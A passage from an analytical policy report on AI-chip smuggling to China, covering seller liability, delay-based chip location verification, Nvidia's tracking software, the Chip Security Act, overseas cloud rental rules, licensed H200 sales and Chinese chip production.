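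Nvidia also has access to government that an ordinary suspect lacks. Huang resigned in November 2026, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later after President Trump intervened. That episode concerned his personal conduct, not an export case, but it suggests that the White House follows the company's affairs closely. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) cites unnamed officials who told the *New York Times* that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Megaspeed investigators in August 2025, saying he had permission from the head of BIS. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports a broader accusation, with one source saying cases "died inside Commerce". If these anonymous claims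 are true, having one dominant seller weakened the government's enforcement as well as the company's.

### What a bank would have had to ask

Banks face a similar problem, since criminals need them to move money and each new account brings in business. To address this, a 2016 US Treasury rule requires banks to identify anyone who owns 25 per cent or more of a company that opens an account, and one person who controls it. Banks must also watch for suspicious transactions and report them to the government, and the law protects them from being sued over those reports.

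Regulators can punish a bank for having weak checks without proving that it knew a particular payment was criminal. TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion in 2024 after pleading guilty to charges centred on its inadequate controls against money laundering. Chip sellers have no equivalent duty to maintain adequate checks. They must respond to warning signs, but a seller that sees none can generally go ahead with a sale that needs no licence.

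A bank would first have asked who owned Megaspeed. C4ADS found a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. Alibaba had reportedly lent Megaspeed money and taken its Malaysian business as security. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly told a White House official in 2026 that the former executive was "not as important" in Megaspeed as she had claimed, but a person familiar with the case told Reuters that the executive is the "Owner-1" in the December indictment. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent was Chinese, its purchases needed a licence wherever the servers went.

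Ownership checks are limited because banks rely largely on what customers tell them, and a front company can name a front man as its owner. Data-centre capacity is harder to fake. Grunewald writes that the roughly $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case reportedly went to a Bangkok company called OBON and would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. A seller could have spotted the problem from public figures before shipping.

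After the sale, though, a chip seller is much worse placed than a bank to monitor its customers. A bank sees each payment through an account, while a chip seller may never hear from the buyer again. C4ADS therefore wants sellers or governments to verify end users after delivery. Nvidia could include a right of inspection in its contracts and require server builders and resellers to do the same with their own customers.

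### Making sellers pay for diverted chips

Congress could go further and make sellers liable whenever one of their chips turned up in China without a licence, even if they hadn't known it would end up there. This would extend BIS's power to fine honest mistakes to cover diversion by a later owner. Sellers could no longer avoid liability by not checking where their chips went, and the fine would fall on a company with money in the United States instead of a shell company abroad.

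Its effect would depend on the shortage. Suppose a chip sells for $37,000 and earns the seller $25,000, the fine is twice the price, and the authorities detect a quarter of diverted chips. The expected fine on a chip that the buyer is certain to divert is then

0.25 × $74,000 = $18,500

If the seller refuses the order, it may be able to sell the same chip to someone else. The table shows how suspicious the seller would have to be before refusing made financial sense.

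| Chance of finding another buyer | Expected profit lost by refusing | Refuse if the risk of diversion is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $25,000 | never |
| 50% | $12,500 | 68% |
| 90% | $2,500 | 14% |
| 99% | $250 | 1.4% |

When many buyers are waiting for chips, even a modest fine gives the seller good reason to turn away doubtful customers. In a glut, the same fine wouldn't stop it from supplying a buyer it was sure would divert the chips, although fear of prosecution might. For liability to remain a deterrent after the shortage ended, Congress would have to raise the fines or BIS would have to detect a larger share of violations.

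Sellers would also turn away some honest customers. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them cost more than their business was worth, and a start-up in Kuala Lumpur that wanted fifty servers could be turned away for the same reason. Such mistakes would do more harm in a market with one dominant seller, because a company that Nvidia rejects has far fewer alternatives than a customer rejected by a bank.

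Liability without any defence could also discourage reporting, because a seller that reported finding its chips in Shenzhen would give BIS the evidence to fine it. Congress could instead copy the banking model more closely and spare a seller from liability if it had checked its customer's owners and data centre and promptly reported any missing chips. Nvidia would then have a reason to demand the same checks from every server builder and distributor it supplies, and few of them could easily refuse.

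## Can the chips themselves report where they are?

A running accelerator can prove its identity over a network, and the time its reply takes sets a maximum on how far away it can be. A chip designer could use this to check thousands of chips a day without visiting any of them. But a chip that is switched off can't reply, so how well the check works depends largely on what happens to owners whose chips don't reply.

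### Turning a delay into a distance

The leading proposal relies on "landmark" servers, which are trusted computers at known places. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* uses the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. A check on it would go like this:

1. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
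2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The server stops the clock when the signed reply arrives.
4. The server confirms from the signature which chip replied, and converts the time into a maximum distance.

The second step is attestation. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply. The key stays inside the chip, so a computer near the landmark can't reply for a chip in another country.

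The signal has to travel both ways, so

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. A reply that arrives after 1 millisecond has covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 100 kilometres. Light travels about 50% faster in a vacuum, and radio links come close to that speed, so a cautious operator would use the last column of this table.

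| Round-trip time | Maximum distance, fibre | Maximum distance, speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A chip that replies to a query from Singapore within 5 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen, because no signal can travel faster than light.

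A slow reply proves very little. If the server waits 30 milliseconds, the chip might be in Shenzhen, or it might be just across the strait in Johor, on a busy network or an indirect route. A sensible rule would therefore require the owner to produce a fast reply, and treat a slow one only as a reason to investigate further. The server can also try many times and keep the fastest reply. If congestion spoils four attempts out of five, twenty attempts have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that congestion hasn't slowed.

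Some systems estimate a chip's position by comparing how long it takes to reply with what is normal for the area, which makes them easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner can slow replies down to hide where a chip is, or use unusually fast connections to make it seem to be somewhere else. Fast connections don't defeat a limit based on the speed of light, because no signal can travel faster than that.

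Satellite positioning would be more precise than the delay method, but false signals can fool a GPS receiver and data centre walls often block genuine ones, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the delay method from the think tank IAPS, treats the lower precision as acceptable because the method only has to place a chip within an area as large as a country.

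Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal covers that distance and back in fibre in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is easily good enough to tell Malaysia from China. The margin is smaller in northern Vietnam because Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds to be certain that a chip was not in China. The method also cannot tell two neighbouring data centres apart, so it would miss a server that moved from its declared buyer to a Chinese firm's unlicensed subsidiary nearby.

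### What Nvidia has built

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have made a rudimentary version of the method work on Nvidia's H100. The prototype shows that a chip already on the market can do what the method requires of it, but it is a weak test of how the method would hold up against an owner who wanted to cheat.

Nvidia's own version is part of Fleet Intelligence, free, optional software for data-centre operators that it introduced in 2025. The software collects telemetry (routine readings from the servers) and measures communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald describe a system in which Nvidia runs the servers that measure the delay. At the launch, Nvidia said the software could only read data from the chips, not change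 how they worked.

Nvidia has since made the software less optional. In an earlier step, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30, 2026, three days before its chief executive's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out accelerators) outside the United States. Its stated aim was to help combat "the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

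Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is around 1 per cent of the roughly 10 million it had shipped by the end of 2025, and Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. The announcement included no starting date, list of chip models or penalty for operators who refuse. The signed replies reportedly work only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Since the H100 prototype also worked, this limit may come more from Nvidia's software than from its older hardware.

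Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling. But the company doesn't seem to have published any results, such as how many chips have failed a check or whether a failed check has ever exposed a diversion. Until it does, the case for location verification rests on physics, a prototype and simulations.

### Is it cheaper than sending an inspector?

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware, the built-in software that chips would need, would cost under $1 million. A network of landmark servers would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS had earlier suggested that setting up a purely software-based scheme and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million, presumably with a much smaller network. Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is about a tenth of BIS's enforcement budget. Nvidia shipped something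 over a million chips in the last quarter of 2025, and at that rate the network would cost less than $3 for each chip shipped in a year.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), the most thorough assessment so far, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Its researchers judged five kinds of checks by whether the results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. The researchers also simulated more than 10 million scenarios. One of them told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks.

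The 10 million scenarios are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from one model. If smugglers found a way to defeat the checks in a way the model doesn't allow for, all 10 million would be wrong. The direction of the result is still believable, because an extra challenge costs almost nothing once the servers exist, while an extra inspection needs a person and often a flight. CSET itself thinks the shortcomings of location checks have received too little attention, and wants inspectors to follow up the leads that the checks produce.

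Those leads will include false alarms. If BIS monitored a million chips and 1 per cent of those in the right place failed to reply in time each month, it would get about 10,000 false alarms a month. An agency with 25 enforcement officials abroad could not investigate each one separately. But chips in one building share a connection, so most of these failures would come in large groups, and a phone call to one operator might explain thousands of them.

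### Chips that don't reply

A server can't sign a response to a location check while it is packed in a box, so these checks can't detect a diversion on the way from the factory to the data centre. In several of the court cases, the chips allegedly never reached a data centre outside China. Physical trackers could detect some of these diversions. According to anonymous sources cited by Reuters, American authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers (heise online, *US authorities allegedly secretly build location trackers into AI servers*).

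A chip's failure to reply can still be useful if the rules treat it as a warning. If the software is optional, a smuggler can leave it uninstalled and look no different from the many lawful owners who haven't installed it either. If every chip is in a registry and its owner must get it to reply within a set time of delivery, a smuggler has to explain why a thousand servers have never replied.

Such a deadline could have prevented most of the sales in the Super Micro case. Company-1 bought an average of $24 million of servers a week for two years. If the server builder had stopped deliveries to any customer whose machines had not replied within 90 days, Company-1 would have received about $310 million of servers at that pace before deliveries stopped, an eighth of what it allegedly bought. The dummy servers in its warehouse would not have helped, because a replica has no key to sign with.

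A smuggler could start again with another front company, but would have to win a seller's trust every few months. Switching the servers on to pass one check and then shipping them to China wouldn't work for long either if the checks continued. Some lawful buyers would miss the deadline because their buildings had no power yet, and a visit would be worth the money in those cases.

This method largely wouldn't work on chips that have already reached China, because their owners won't install an update whose purpose is to expose them. The problem would shrink as new chips replaced old ones. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, then two years after a requirement took effect, chips sold before it would make up only 16 per cent of all the capacity ever sold.

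A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A server in Johor would pass the check even if a company in Beijing were renting it.

### Stolen keys and untrustworthy servers

The method depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted the key could make a chip seem to be where it wasn't. They call this the main security problem and think chips probably need better protection against tampering first.

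How much this matters depends on what an attack costs. The broker who resold $180 million of hardware would have cleared about $8,500 a chip on the costs assumed earlier. Extracting a key could easily use up that margin if it took expensive equipment and had to be repeated for every chip. A foreign intelligence service that wanted a few hundred chips for a weapons laboratory might pay anyway. A flaw that could be exploited on every chip of one model is a more serious danger to the controls as a whole, because the cost of finding it could be spread over thousands of chips.

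Someone who took over a landmark server could falsify its measurements without touching any chip. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing many landmarks around the highest-risk countries and keeping a registry of where each chip belongs. If several servers measure each chip, false times from one server should conflict with the times from the others.

The operator of the servers also needs to want accurate answers. Nvidia runs the servers in its own arrangement, and missing chips would embarrass it. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead. It also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after several resales, so that no sale interrupts the tracking.

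### Chips that would stop working

Location checks produce information, but they don't stop a diverted chip from running. Researchers have proposed stronger features that would.

A chip could be designed to need a new digital licence every few months, and to slow down or stop without one. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned a bill that would require chips to be tracked and prevent them from starting up if they weren't properly licensed.

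An expiring licence would deter smuggling far more than a location check would. An H200 that earns $4.00 an hour brings in about $8,600 in 90 days, but it sells for $27,000 or more. A buyer who expected the chip to stop working after 90 days would not pay even the legal price, let alone a smuggler's. If each renewal also required a fast reply from a permitted place, the chip would stop without one, and BIS would no longer need to work out what a slow reply meant.

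Intel has already used the basic technique to sell server processors with extra features that customers unlock by buying a licence. Intel loses a fee if a customer gets round such a lock, but China's government would have strategic reasons to break a lock on accelerators and could put many more people to work on it. The permit system would also have to be extremely reliable, because a long enough failure could shut down hospitals' and banks' computers along with smuggled ones.

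A second idea is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, but their version also relies on inspectors having physical access to the chips, which they would not have in a secret data centre in China.

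Such a limit would help with only one of the controls' two aims. Isolated groups of 128 chips would be nearly useless for training a frontier model by today's usual methods, though methods that need less communication would weaken the limit. A military laboratory could still run a finished model on one group.

The third feature is a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one design, a case holds the accelerator and a secure processor that can control which other chips the accelerator connects to. The case destroys the chip if it detects interference. An enclosure would make keys harder to steal and the other limits harder to remove, but it wouldn't stop smuggling by itself. It would also have to let out the heat of a 1,000-watt chip and survive years of repairs without a false alarm, which could destroy hardware worth $37,000.

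In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But they wrote that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research. Location checks are much closer to use than any of these three, so most of the political argument has been about them.

### Back doors

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected back doors in its H20 chip, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to access or control it. The regulator cited the American proposals to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of one.

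Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, attacked the idea of built-in "kill switches" the following month. He argued mainly that any mechanism for switching off a chip remotely is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments can also look for. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access. The government dropped it after a researcher found a serious flaw and few people wanted to buy it.

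Reber's argument is strong against remote shut-off. If attackers learned to trigger it, they could disable a large part of the world's computing capacity at once, including computers in the country that required it. An expiring licence is somewhat safer because nobody sends the chip a command to stop. But a government could get the same result more slowly by refusing to renew the licence, and data centre operators in France or India would be right to worry about that.

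The argument is much weaker against a check in which the chip only signs a number, because such a check gives nobody a way to stop the chip and can reveal as little as the chip's general location. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points out that chips already transmit a good deal of data about their temperature and power use, so a location signal would add little. This partly answers the privacy objection, though an owner may reasonably care whether the data goes to its own engineers or to a server whose operator is accountable to the American government.

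A buyer still has to trust that the software does only what the designer promises. Publishing the code and letting outside experts test it would help. But buyers of Nvidia's chips already depend on Nvidia for firmware, so the company could already sabotage its customers without a location check.

The reported trackers in server shipments probably did more to support China's suspicions than anything in the H20. Unlike a feature built into the chip, they were allegedly added by agents to particular shipments after manufacture, and they can't control a chip. That distinction may not reassure a Chinese official deciding whether to approve imports. The official's doubts matter for Nvidia's lawful sales to China, but not for the argument about smuggling, because a smuggler's customers have no right to the chips.

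### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House. In July 2025 the White House also directed the government, in its AI Action Plan, to explore location features. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to the bill record *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. The Super Micro indictment a week earlier had made the bill more urgent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

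Its supporters then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, an annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that a package of changes to the Senate's version would include it. The requirement was not yet law in mid-November, when negotiations were continuing and the final text was due in December.

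The semiconductor industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia's engineers seem to disagree. Foster, who supports the bill, said the company's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But two weeks later the company announced that it would require foreign neoclouds to use its own tool, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible.

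The trade groups' stronger objection is that nobody has tried the technology on a global scale. The CAIS Action Fund calls this circular, because the industry opposes the deployment that would provide the test. CSET has a more practical answer, which is to let each company choose its own method at first and have BIS decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one.

The bill leaves a lot of room for choice in how to check where chips are. The committee's version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), requires a mechanism that can reliably show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, "to the maximum extent practicable". Delay-based checks are one option and regular audits at the buyer's site are another. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), also allowed an American company to certify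 that it still had all its chips under secure control. The Commerce Department would decide what was good enough, so even if Congress passed the bill, chips might never have to sign a challenge.

Rehman, who has no legal training, raises two sound objections. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, and a company that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold during that year would make up 60 per cent of all the capacity sold by then.

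The bill does not require remote shut-off, but its original version directed the government to assess and develop further security mechanisms, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *Chip Security Act 2025*. Critics of kill switches therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step toward them, even if the checks themselves are harmless.

Very few companies would have to do the engineering. By Voronoi's count, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon supplied 97 per cent of the new capacity in the last quarter of 2025. Leaving out Google and Amazon, which have kept most of their chips for themselves, Nvidia and AMD supplied 96 per cent of the rest. Nvidia alone could cover most of the chips that smugglers want.

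## If smuggling stopped, could the same buyers get computing power another way?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. Without smuggled chips, Chinese buyers could rent chips abroad, buy older Nvidia chips under licence, or use Chinese-made chips. Each option has limits, and renting abroad and buying under licence both became harder within a few days of each other in November 2026.

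### Renting chips abroad

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, the data-centre operator buys, houses and repairs the servers. Engineers in Beijing log in, send their programs and data, and copy the finished model, which fits on a few hard drives, back to China.

Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly this way, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. Many customers in South-East Asia sign up for five to seven years. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. That would be $1.83 per chip per hour over five years, or $3.04 over three. Both are below the $4.00 an hour that the weaker H200 rented for at the time. The rent normally also covers the building, power and repairs, which a smuggler's customer has to arrange separately.

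The time signals take to reach China probably matters little for large-scale training on these chips, because chips that train a model together need fast links to one another but not to the engineers. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the chips this way because of the delay, though one of its readers objected that it hardly matters. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

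Nobody knows how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. To get the upper figure, which is a ceiling, King starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent chips out, which leaves 16 million. Subtracting what American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and further deductions leave about 9 million. The lower figure comes from deals reported by journalists, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it.

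ChinaTalk's median estimate of about 1 million includes an allowance for undiscovered deals. Its largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their capacity served Chinese firms, and none would say.

The rental market could therefore serve the smugglers' customers. An extra 480,000 H100-equivalents would be about 5 per cent of King's 9 million. Other customers already use much of that capacity, so new ones would have to outbid them or wait for new data centres.

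### What the November rule restricts

BIS has long been able to attach conditions on cloud services to its export licences, but Carnegie found that it had not historically used this power. Under the November 2026 rule, a company needs a licence to send accelerators to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies based in China or owned by a Chinese parent. The same applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

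Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

or roughly 300 B200s. Tencent's Japanese deal is about fifty times as large. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training run of its V3 model in 2024, which 760 H100s could supply in about five months. The rule therefore leaves room to train a model of that size, but not one that needs tens of thousands of chips.

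The threshold applies to each data centre, or to a group of "linked" centres that work as a single system. A company could rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected buildings and stay under the threshold. That would be a poor way to train a frontier model, but it would work well for running a finished one. A weapons laboratory that wanted a few hundred chips would also be under the threshold. Carnegie counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

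The rule appears not to cover data centres in the United States, because it applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent computing power there too, but prefer other countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home.

The exemption for commercial recommender systems could be very large. ByteDance and Alibaba, two of the biggest renters, depend on such systems, so they have some of the strongest claims to it. But the same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next, and an operator that leases a whole building to one tenant may not see which the tenant is doing. Power and network readings could help the operator tell, since training a large language model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, but a tenant could disguise the pattern or mix the two kinds of work.

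Operators that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a licence. BIS says that those who continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that needs new chips every year, but a much weaker one to an operator that has filled its building for a single Chinese tenant and still has five years of rent to collect. BIS will review applications case by case, so it may let many of these contracts continue.

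An operator needs a licence when it begins to supply Chinese customers above the threshold, even if the chips have already arrived and it had no part in exporting them.

Checking compliance for rented chips should be easier than finding smuggled ones. Rented chips stay in one place, the tenant pays regularly, and the operator has to record which machines each tenant may use. An inspector could compare those records with the building's power bills and the operator's income, then check again six months later.

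The hard part is finding out who is really renting the chips. The rule covers indirect access and requires ownership checks, but a Beijing company could go through an unrelated Singapore firm that sublets chips it has rented. Very large deals would be difficult to hide this way. Tencent's contract would cost at least $170 million a year even if it ran for seven years, and an operator should ask how an unknown firm can pay that. Smaller deals are easier to hide, because ten operators could each rent 700 chips to a different front company without any of them knowing the total. BIS could calculate that total only if operators reported their customers to it.

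### Buying older chips with a licence

President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25 per cent surcharge (Albergotti, *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2025). The chips pass through the United States so that the government can collect the surcharge as a tariff (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The exporter must meet the January rule's conditions on supply, testing and customer checks, and must also give BIS a list of remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

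Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 to Tencent and 75,000 to Alibaba, according to House committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If all the chips were as powerful as an H200, they would provide as much computing power as nearly two years of smuggling at the 2025 rate. Tencent's allowance is twice the limit of 75,000 chips per customer that King mentions, so the limit either was not firm or applied to each licence separately.

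Few of these chips have reached mainland China. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Nvidia had sold none there because Beijing had not let companies buy them (Devdiscourse, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*). In July, the head of BIS told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

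By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Chinese technology companies wanted them, but Beijing was reluctant to rely more on American technology. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so Beijing was the main obstacle to moving the chips to the mainland.

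The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to October 25, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. At $27,000 each, that is about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth $16 billion. Nvidia may not have sold most of the Hong Kong stock yet. It started the year with about 700,000 unsold H200s and could have moved many of them there to wait for buyers. The two sources may also have overstated the number.

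On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason.

Prices on the mainland suggest that Beijing's limits are keeping H200s scarce there. A university procurement notice of October 21 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, a little over $60,000, or more than twice the licensed price. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) also found a quote for an eight-chip server at roughly triple the price of a year earlier, but did not establish that anyone paid it. At these prices, someone could make a large profit by carrying chips from Hong Kong to Shenzhen. But Chinese customs officers have a reason to enforce their own government's limits, unlike American controls.

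### The empty office

BIS has cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s. One of them, New Matrix, was 17 months old and had permission to assemble the chips into servers. The New York Times visited its listed address in Beijing and found an empty office with wires hanging from the ceiling, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation. The property managers had no record of the company.

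Two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road's fund. In September the newspaper had found that an office of Maginfra, another approved company, appeared to be unused. Analysts link Maginfra to the blacklisted server maker Inspur. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper. BIS says it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and Nvidia says it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology.

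An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front, because it may work elsewhere. But a server assembler needs a workshop, and BIS could have asked to see it before approving the licence. Unlike with a smuggler's front company, the government had New Matrix's name in advance. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that the head of BIS had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. If they are right, the approval may have had more to do with haste than with deception.

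### Chips made in China

Chinese companies had made accelerators with the combined computing power of about 904,000 H100s by the end of 2025, according to ChinaTalk's count. Huawei accounted for more than three-quarters of that capacity.

| Maker and chip | Chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 0.77 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 0.34 |
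| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 0.15 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 0.26 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 0.17 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 0.13 |

Nvidia has lost most of its legal business in China to Chinese chipmakers. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. According to James, Chinese chips already led the market when the first licensed H200s arrived in August 2026.

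To make up for the loss of smuggled chips, Huawei would have to nearly double its output. It shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or about 530,000 a year at that rate. Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028, even as Chinese memory production grows. By then Nvidia will also get about nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which puts Huawei's output at

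1 ÷ (11 × 9) ≈ 1 per cent of Nvidia's

If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would have eleven times as much in all, and its output would rise to about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Chinese foundries can't buy EUV machines, so Huawei has to use older, 5 to 7 nanometre-class manufacturing processes. It hopes to compensate by stacking circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding, but the first accelerator to use it isn't due until 2030.

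Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. This doesn't measure China's total capacity, but the size of a cluster matters for training. Developers can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. If the accelerators were all Ascend 910Cs, they would equal about 38,000 H100s.

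### Do the controls speed up Chinese chip-making?

Jensen Huang has argued for years that the controls help Nvidia's Chinese rivals by giving them a market without competition. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes how the shift to Chinese suppliers could become permanent. Customers get used to local suppliers and developers write for local software, so even if Washington later dropped the controls, Nvidia might find that nobody wanted to switch back.

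The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that China can't make enough chips, whatever its customers prefer. It calculates that sales of three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than the country's own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. It also says that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. By Voronoi's shipment figures, the second claim is overstated. A hundredfold increase would take Huawei to 13 million H100-equivalents a quarter, against about 18.5 million for Nvidia if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold a year until the end of 2027. But a tenfold increase, which would still be remarkable, would take Huawei to only 7 per cent of Nvidia's output.

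Much depends on whether Huawei's output is limited by demand or by a shortage of components. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, a ban on Nvidia's chips can't raise its output next year. The ban lets Huawei charge more and invest the extra money, but new memory and chip factories take years to build.

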